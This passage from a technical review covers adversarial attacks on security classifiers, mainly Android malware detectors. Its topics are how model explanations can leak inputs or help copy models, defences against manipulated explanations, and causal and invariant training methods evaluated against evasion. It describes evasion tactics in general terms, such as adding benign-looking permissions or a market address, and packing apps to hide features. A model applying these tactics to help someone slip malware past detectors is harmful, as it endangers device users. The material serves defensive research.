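In a linear model, a feature with a weight of 2.0, an average of 0.5 and a Shapley value of 1.0 must have a value of 1. A company that shares explanations of its alerts may therefore reveal details of the emails or traffic that triggered them. Explanations of more complex models allow only approximate reconstruction of the inputs.

Oksuz and colleagues point out that measuring how much explanations help an attacker requires comparing the same attacker with and without them, using the same number of queries. Many studies also vary other factors. In one that isolated the effect better, adding explanations raised the accuracy of copied image classifiers by up to 1.25 percentage points on MNIST and 9.25 on CIFAR-10. Most of the evidence comes from images and general tabular data, so the size of the risk for security classifiers is uncertain.

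### Restricted, coarser or readable

Withholding explanations altogether would make it harder for analysts to judge alerts and to use a model's output in court. Nadeem and colleagues note that courts don't accept such output as evidence unless a forensic analyst can justify how it bears on the case.

Restricting access to explanations works best where analysts and attackers are clearly different people, as in a company's own security team. It is much harder for a product that anyone can buy, because the attacker may be a customer. Query limits slow attackers down, but less so if each explanation discloses a lot. Attackers can also estimate explanations from the model's ordinary outputs or obtain leaked reports.

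A defender could make explanations coarser by naming the main features without giving numbers, or by adding noise to the numbers. In the results so far, the effect depends on what the defender wants to protect. In one study, clipping, masking and noise reduced leakage about which examples were in the training data by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. In another, a simple perturbation of the explanations changed the accuracy of a copied model by no more than 0.65 percentage points.

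Differential privacy limits how much any single training record can affect a model. This guarantee also covers explanations computed from the trained model alone, but it does not protect the input being explained or stop anyone from copying the model.

The third option is an inherently readable model, such as a small decision tree or a linear detector like Drebin. The model is its own explanation, so nobody can give a false explanation of its decisions without being contradicted by the model itself. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this with an adversary.

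A linear model's weights can mislead even when anyone can read them. This happened with the bank's loan model because two features carried the same information. A reader would have to know that taxes are always 0.4 times income to see that the two large weights nearly cancel. Drebin has half a million features, too many for anyone to check every such relationship by hand.

A defender can use a readable model and still restrict access to it. If the model leaks, the attacker learns all of it at once. Whether that is worse than having attackers gradually copy a complex model depends on how many queries they can make. A readable model seems the better choice for a defender who controls who sees it and loses little accuracy by simplifying it.

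### What the proposed defences guarantee

Dombrowski and colleagues trace the problem to curvature, meaning how sharply the gradient turns between neighbouring inputs. In the one-dimensional example, the slope of g changes from 11 to −9 over a distance of 0.003. Their defence computes the explanation from a smoothed copy of the network, in which each sharp bend becomes a gentle curve:

softplus(x) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βx))

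A smaller β gives a smoother curve. They prove that, between two inputs with the same output, the direction of the gradient can change by at most β · C times the distance between them, where C is a constant that depends on the network's weights. This distance is measured along the surface of inputs with that output, so it can be long even if the inputs look nearly identical. In their experiments, smoothing recovered the original explanations, and attacks aimed at the smoothed method were less successful but still had some effect. The analyst also gets an explanation of the smoothed network, which differs slightly from the network that made the decision.

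Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along the surface of real inputs. In the loan example, taxes must rise by 0.4 whenever income rises by 1. The slope in that direction is 0.1 for the original model and 400.1 − 0.4 · 1000 = 0.1 for the manipulated one, so the manipulation no longer works. This guarantee requires a good estimate of the surface, and it does not cover features that are only 0 or 1, because there is no direction to keep. For those features, it is better to query the model only on valid inputs, using rules like those El-Mahmoud and colleagues wrote for network traffic.

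To check whether background data were cherry-picked, an auditor can use a statistical test to compare the model's outputs on that data with its outputs on a random sample of the training data. The auditor needs access to the training data and has to trust that the provider shared the background data it actually used.

Averaging several explanation methods helps against an attacker who targets only one of them, as Baniecki and Biecek describe. But the manipulated models in Mia and Pritom's tests misled both SHAP and LIME. Mia and Pritom believe reliable defences are available for only two of their six attacks, those that exploit unrealistic inputs or SHAP's background data.

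Any such defence also has limits. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a proof that a provider can make an unfair model look fair, even when its predictions are public, if the auditor relies on explanations computed after training instead of inspecting the model.

### What an analyst can still conclude

*When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) points out that a plausible explanation may convince even an expert that a wrong label is right. Someone who sees only the label may well notice the mistake. Misleading explanations are a particular danger with malware, because an analyst can't recognise a malicious program at a glance, as they could a dog in a photo.

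How far an analyst can trust an explanation depends on who controls the model, the input and the explanation method. If the defender trained the model, has kept it safe from tampering and chose the background data, an attacker can distort the explanation only through the input. The explanation is then reasonable evidence of what the model responded to, within the limits of the method. If an outside vendor supplies both the model and its explanations, the analyst can check only whether they are consistent with each other. Bordt and colleagues argue that anyone who can query the model for such a check should test its decisions directly and ignore the explanations. For an alert, the analyst would change the suspected feature and see whether the label changes.

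Neither kind of access shows whether the file is malicious, but an analyst can find out by treating the listed features as leads. If the explanation of a flagged app highlights a server address, the analyst can check whether the app contacts that server and what it sends. That evidence comes from the app, so it holds even if the attribution was wrong. An explanation that lists only harmless features is a poor reason to close an alert, because a malware author can add harmless features to an app and a tampered model can hide the harmful ones.

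## Whether training on causal features makes a classifier robust

A developer could try to stop a classifier from learning shortcuts, rather than look for them after training. Some researchers expect a large benefit from this because they think adversarial inputs work by exploiting features that merely correlate with the label. If so, a classifier confined to causal features would resist attack, because an attacker could change its answer only by changing what the input really is.

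### Attacks as tampering with confounders

*Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (Tang, Tao and Zhang, 2021) makes this argument for images. Pictures of the digit 1 contain many vertical edges, so a network can recognise a 1 by counting those edges instead of learning its shape. Adding faint vertical edges to a picture of another digit can then make the network classify it as a 1.

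In their formal version, a permitted alteration is too small to change what the image shows, so it does not change P(Y | do(X)), the causal effect of the image on the label. If the network's output changes anyway, they conclude that the alteration must have acted on the difference between P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)), which is due to confounding.

To illustrate this, they made images of triangles, squares and circles that also contained small coloured blocks. Each shape had a usual colour, which 80% of its blocks shared. Attacks on an ordinary network mostly recoloured the blocks, while attacks on a network trained with their method had to change the shapes.

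So attackers exploit a confounded feature when a network relies on one. But the formal argument also requires the network's output to be the true probability of the label, even for altered images unlike any in the training data. Training doesn't determine the output for such images, so a network that uses only shape could still respond erratically to a slightly altered shape.

### How an instrumental variable works

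Confounders in images are usually unknown, so researchers can't simply hold them fixed, but they can use an instrumental variable instead. *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2023) explains this method with the economist David Card's research on education and earnings. Able people may both study longer and earn more, so comparing earnings by years of schooling can exaggerate the effect of schooling. Card used distance to the nearest college as the instrument, because living nearby makes people more likely to study but presumably does not affect their earnings in any other way.

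Suppose that x is extra years of schooling, y is earnings, c is ability, and r is 1 for people who grew up near a college and 0 for everyone else:

x = c + r

y = 2x + 3c

In this example, each year of schooling adds 2 to earnings. Among people who live equally far from a college, those with one more year of schooling earn 5 more because they are also more able. People who live near a college have, on average, one more year of schooling than people who live far from one. If average ability is the same in both groups, those near a college earn 2 more on average. Dividing the difference in earnings by the difference in schooling then gives the true effect without measuring ability.

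This works only if the instrument is unrelated to the confounder, affects the outcome only through the variable under study, and changes that variable.

### Random masks as the instrument

Tang and colleagues use a random mask as their instrument. It keeps many pixels near a chosen centre and fewer towards the edges, roughly as the human retina does. The mask is independent of the image's content, so it meets the first condition.

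Their method, CiiV, applies nine masks with different centres to each image. Let αᵢ be the share of pixels that mask i keeps. Tang and colleagues assume that the causal part of the network's output, D, grows in proportion to this share, while the confounded part, k, does not:

Yᵢ ≈ αᵢ · D + k

For two masks i and j, the causal part then cancels out:

αⱼ · Yᵢ − αᵢ · Yⱼ = (αⱼ − αᵢ) · k

Training adds the size of the left-hand side, weighted by β, to the ordinary loss, which pushes k towards zero. In practice, the penalty applies to the network's internal features instead of its final scores.

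The proportionality assumption is doubtful. A mask over the left edge of an 8 can make it look like a 3, even though the mask hides only a small part of the causal evidence. The penalty applies to anything that isn't proportional to coverage, whether or not it is confounded.

The main test used AutoAttack, a set of four automatic attacks introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, CiiV matched adversarial training, which trains a network on altered images:

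| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| CiiV | 86.9% | 43.2% |
| Adversarial training | 83.9% | 43.2% |
| CiiV and adversarial training | 81.4% | 54.2% |

On mini-ImageNet, a harder set of photos, CiiV alone reached 8.7% and adversarial training 13.5%.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the masks rather than the causal penalty. On CIFAR-100, the masks alone raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 18.3%, and the penalty added another 4.7 points. Accuracy also depends heavily on the amount of randomness. CiiV adds random noise to the brightness and averages several noisy copies of the image. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 57.3% with one copy to 37.9% with five. Tang and colleagues think that noise suppresses confounded patterns, but noise can also disrupt an attack that needs a reliable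 gradient, which would make the network look more robust than it is.

Evidence from other defences makes the second possibility serious. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that attacks designed for random defences worked much better than AutoAttack against random image transformations, even when AutoAttack averaged over ten random draws. AutoAttack's developers had recommended it for random defences because it always reduced accuracy below the published figures. Both findings can be true because an attack can outperform a weak earlier test and still miss many alterations that would fool the classifier.

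Nobody designed AutoAttack with knowledge of CiiV, although Tang and colleagues call it adaptive. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had tried adaptive attacks of their own, and concluded that such attacks can't be automated. No independent adaptive attack on CiiV seems to have been published. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) tested CiiV again with AutoAttack and reported 94.9% accuracy on handwritten digits and 78.4% on pictures of clothing. Those tests included CiiV for comparison and were not designed to exploit its weaknesses.

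Applying CiiV to security raises another problem. Tang and colleagues say it targets only fragile local patterns, not meaningful confounders such as the keyboard that often appears next to a monitor. They consider this harmless because an attacker is not allowed to add or erase a keyboard. But a malware author can do the equivalent, for example by writing the address play.google.com into an app.

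### Changes in features as the instrument

Kim and colleagues look for causal features inside networks that have already had adversarial training. Their instrument Z is the change that an attack causes in the features of a late layer:

Z = features of the altered image − features of the original

The variable under study, T, is the features of the altered image, and the outcome Y is the causal features that would give the correct label. A model h should estimate Y from T so well that Z says nothing about the remaining error:

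E[Y − h(T) | Z] = 0

To train h, the researchers use a second model, g, as an opponent:

min over h, max over g, of E[(Y − h(T)) · g(Z)]

The opponent searches for the features on which h has the largest error, and h learns to reduce that error. Because Y is unobservable, the researchers use the probability of the correct label to measure the error. In a step they call CAFE, they then retrain the network with an extra penalty that pulls its response to altered images towards the estimated causal features.

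Z is a much less convincing instrument than the distance to a college. An attack normally computes its alteration from the image, the network and the correct label, so Z can depend on every confounder the network has learned. Kim and colleagues argue that Z doesn't affect the outcome directly because the network's accuracy is 0.0% when Z is its only input. But with ten equally common classes, an uninformative input would give about 10% accuracy. An accuracy of zero suggests that Z consistently steers the network away from the correct label, and is therefore related to that label.

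Adding CAFE to five kinds of adversarial training on three networks raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack in all fifteen cases, by 0.6 to 3.9 percentage points. The three largest gains came with the most basic kind of adversarial training, and the other twelve were at most 1.3 points. AutoAttack is a fairer test of CAFE than of CiiV, because CAFE changes only the training and adds no randomness when the network is in use. Still, the best network classified only 51.3% of the altered images correctly, and all the networks had adversarial training even without CAFE.

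Newer causal defences have higher reported accuracy. *CausalDiff* (2024) uses a diffusion model to separate the factors that cause an image's category from all others, and reports 86.39% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, 4.01 points above the best earlier defence. This result doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the causal separation and how much from the diffusion model.

### One classifier for every environment

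Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, needs no instrument. It needs training data from several environments, meaning sources or periods in which the same task comes with different accidental patterns. The method looks for a representation Φ of the input on which one classifier w is the best possible in every training environment:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), subject to w being optimal on Φ in every environment e

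Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. Ordinary training minimises the loss on all the data together and ignores the condition.

Solving this exactly is impractical, so most researchers use an approximation called IRMv1. It fixes w at 1, lets Φ produce the score directly, and adds a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ]

The slope shows whether the loss in an environment would fall if the scores there were all a little larger or smaller. If it would, the classifier isn't optimal in that environment.

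Suppose that a detector trains on equal numbers of apps from two years. The presence or absence of SEND_SMS predicts the correct label for 80% of the apps in both years. The presence or absence of an app market's address predicts it for 70% in the first year and 90% in the second. The two features are equally accurate on the pooled data, and the best score for either is ±1.39, the log-odds of 80%. For SEND_SMS, the slope is zero in both years. For the address, the score is too large in magnitude in the first year and too small in the second, so the slopes are +0.14 and −0.14 and the penalty is positive. With a large enough λ, the detector keeps SEND_SMS and drops the address. If the address had been right for 80% of apps in both years, the penalty would have been zero and would not have led the detector to drop it.

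### When invariant training works on text

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested IRMv1 under conditions much like this example. They planted shortcuts in book reviews, news articles and film descriptions by adding a word determined by the label, adding a word that shared a hidden cause with the label, or selecting texts so that an existing feature correlated with the label. The shortcut was stronger in one of the two training environments than in the other, and its correlation with the label was reversed in the test data.

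Invariant training beat ordinary training in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On book reviews with a planted word, for example, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 67.2%. But invariant training lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 11.7 points on texts where the shortcut still worked.

Invariant training depends on the shortcut differing in strength between the environments. When the researchers made it equally strong in both, invariant training was no better than ordinary training. Even a small difference helped, and larger ones generally helped more. This may explain the disappointing results in earlier research they cite, which used whatever groups a dataset already contained as the environments.

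Shortcuts with a meaning of their own were harder to remove. In one experiment, the name of one actor went with positive film reviews and the name of another with negative ones. The table shows accuracy with a strong penalty (λ = 100):

| Test reviews | Ordinary training | Invariant training |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| With the actor who fits the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| With the actor who doesn't | 57.4% | 67.1% |

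The invariant classifier depended much less on the actor but did worse on unmodified reviews. A weaker penalty (λ = 10) gave slightly better overall accuracy than ordinary training but reduced the dependence only slightly.

These conditions were favourable because the researchers knew the shortcut, built environments in which it varied, and tested on the same shortcut. They also trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model and warn that the penalty may work less well when a large network can adjust all its parameters.

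### Ten years of Android malware

Malware's accidental patterns change over time, so time periods are a natural choice of environments. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, used this to slow the decline in Android detectors' performance. They trained on apps from 2014, treating each month as one environment, and tested on apps from 2015 to June 2025. The full dataset has 308,637 benign and 48,707 malicious apps.

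TIF trains in two stages. The first uses contrastive learning to group apps of the same class around several centres, so that malware families can have different centres. The second continues the grouping and adds a penalty like IRMv1's, with a separate w for each month.

The table shows results for a neural network that uses Drebin's features. Each figure is a year's average of monthly F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. The contrastive column shows results without the invariance penalty.

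| Test year | Ordinary training | Contrastive learning only | TIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.859 | 0.913 | 0.928 |
| 2017 | 0.752 | 0.782 | 0.815 |
| 2019 | 0.713 | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| 2021 | 0.689 | 0.720 | 0.717 |
| 2023 | 0.638 | 0.658 | 0.665 |
| 2025 | 0.616 | Not reported | 0.654 |

TIF outperformed ordinary training in every year, but its performance also declined over time. From 2016 on, its score was about what the ordinary detector had achieved one to three years earlier. Contrastive learning accounted for more than three quarters of the gain in 2015. The invariance penalty added between 0.015 and 0.044 to the score in each year up to 2019 and almost nothing from 2020 to 2022.

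The gain was 5.78% for new variants of known families and 3.17% for families missing from the training data. Zheng and colleagues use Airpush, a family that shows unwanted advertisements, to explain why what a classifier learns from older malware can carry over to newer malware. After Android restricted apps from running in the background, Airpush's developers changed how it does so, but it still has to fetch the advertisements from a server.

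TIF also made retraining cheaper. In a simulation covering 2015 to 2021, the researchers updated a detector with 100 newly labelled apps whenever its F1 score fell below 0.90. With TIF it needed 38 updates, compared with 65 for an established method. (The trigger uses the true labels, which nobody has in advance in practice.)

Zheng and colleagues call a feature temporally invariant if the share of apps containing it stays roughly constant and always differs between malware and benign apps. A feature can meet this definition without any causal connection to malice, because the definition concerns frequencies. They also leave attacks on the detector out of scope. The TIF results are evidence that invariant training slows a detector's natural ageing, but they weren't meant to show that the detector is harder to evade on purpose.

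### Stability in the past and an adversary's choice

The toy detector's harmless permission shows how a feature can be stable in the training data without being robust to attack. Suppose that benign apps often request the permission, malware seldom does, and the proportions are the same in every month of the training data. Invariant training then gives no reason to remove the permission's weight of −3.0. But the proportions were stable only because nobody had tried to change them, and a malware author who learns about the weight can evade the detector just by adding the permission.

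More months of data don't fix this if they all come from before the attack. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, analyse the problem as a game in which one player publishes a predictor and the other responds by changing some of the features. They point out that, even with infinite data, invariance across the training environments need not extend to the environment the second player creates. Guaranteeing that it does requires knowing which features the second player can change.

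Causal reasoning helps make a classifier robust when the causes are known. Kühne and colleagues give the example of an insurer that predicts claims from a car's safety equipment and colour. A customer can get a lower premium by choosing another colour, which doesn't make an accident less likely. If the insurer uses only causes of accidents, a customer has to reduce the risk to lower the prediction.

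With malware, the causal direction is mostly reversed. The malware author's purpose causes the file's features, so a detector limited to causes of malicious purpose would have almost no features to use. Kühne and colleagues show that, besides the causes of the outcome, a predictor can safely use effects of it that the other player can't change, directly or indirectly, along with the other causes of those effects. They call this whole set the stable blanket and prove that it predicts at least as well as the causes alone, whatever the other player does. In text-message fraud, the stable blanket would include SEND_SMS, a conserved feature, so the detector's developer still has to know what the malware is for.

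The stable blanket doesn't always give the lowest worst-case error. Kühne and colleagues construct an example with an outcome Y that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a feature X₂ that the adversary controls, and a feature X₁ that depends on Y and X₂. X₁ equals Y when X₂ is 0, and is wrong with probability p when X₂ is 1. The stable blanket is empty because the adversary can influence both features, so its predictor always predicts ½ and has an average squared error of 0.25. A predictor that uses X₁ has an error of at most p(1 − p), which is 0.09 if p is 0.1. Discarding every feature an adversary can influence can therefore remove features that remain useful even after the adversary changes them.

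Good average performance across environments can also be mistaken for robustness. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2026) distinguishes methods that aim for good average results in new environments from methods that protect against the worst one. An adversary doesn't pick an environment at random, so a detector that does well in 99 of 100 possible future environments fails if a malware author can bring about the hundredth.

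Slavutsky and Blei also note that invariance methods assume the environment has no direct effect on the label, an assumption that fails when hospitals apply different criteria for the same diagnosis. It can fail for malware labels too. If antivirus companies become stricter about advertising software, two identical apps from different years can get different labels, and no representation of the app could have the same relationship to the label in both years.

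### Causes that the features don't record

Even a real and permanent cause of harm helps a detector only if the detector can observe it. Drebin's features contain few traces of the downloads that make Gappusin apps malicious. No method of training on those features, causal or not, could recover the missing information.

An adversary can also hide a cause from the detector. Airpush must contact a server to show advertisements, and static analysis can find that call in the code. If the author packs the app, the call still happens when the app runs, but the feature vector may no longer contain it. Packing changes the relationship between the app and its features, which the detector depends on, even though contacting the server still leads to advertisements. Zheng and colleagues ended their retraining experiment in 2021 partly because advanced packing had depleted the features after that year.

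### What it costs to change a feature

Defenders of causal training may reply that it can be useful without making evasion impossible. If features tied to the malicious function are harder to change, a detector that relies on them is harder to evade, and some adversaries will give up.

Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, provide the best theoretical support for this reply. In their model, a person who gains δ from a favourable decision changes their features from x to the x′ that maximises

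δ · h(x′) − c(x, x′)

where h(x′) is 1 if the decision is favourable and c is the cost of the change. Nobody spends more than δ. If a bank's classifier uses only causes of repayment, such as income, applicants who change those features also become more likely to repay.

Góis and colleagues prove two results. The first assumes that hidden factors make the outcome uncertain only within a limited range of the causal features, and that people have a large enough budget, δ, to move out of that range. Some causal classifier then makes no errors after people adapt, and this remains true if δ increases further. The second result covers outcomes that always involve chance. After people adapt, the loss of the best causal classifier stays below a fixed limit, but there is no such limit for a classifier that also uses non-causal features. In simulations, a classifier that used a non-causal feature did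 badly when people had a larger budget than it was trained for.

The malware equivalent of a loan applicant who becomes a better applicant is a fraudster who removes SEND_SMS and ends up with a harmless app. That would be good for the defender, but the fraudster has no use for a harmless app and will look for another way to attack. The theorems also assume that the features cause the outcome, whereas in malware the app's purpose mostly causes its features. Finally, the second result limits only the average loss, which can be low even if a few adversaries succeed every time.

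Neither Góis and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues measured how much time and money it takes to change features of real malware. Researchers could measure this by asking experienced programmers to alter working malicious programs until a detector labels them benign, then checking that each program still does its job and earns as much. To compare an ordinary detector with a causally trained one, they would need to use the same programs, features and false-positive rate for both.

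The experiment would have to measure the work needed for the easiest successful evasion, not the average work needed to change a feature. Suppose that replacing SEND_SMS means a month of work on a new way to make money, but the detector still has the harmless permission with its weight of −3.0. The easiest evasion, adding that permission, then takes a minute. The experiment would also have to count how often a malware author can reuse the work, since a tool that takes a month to build adds little work per program if it disguises thousands of them. If the easiest evasion of the causally trained detector still took clearly more work after accounting for reuse, and more than the potential gain would justify for many malware authors, that would support the reply.
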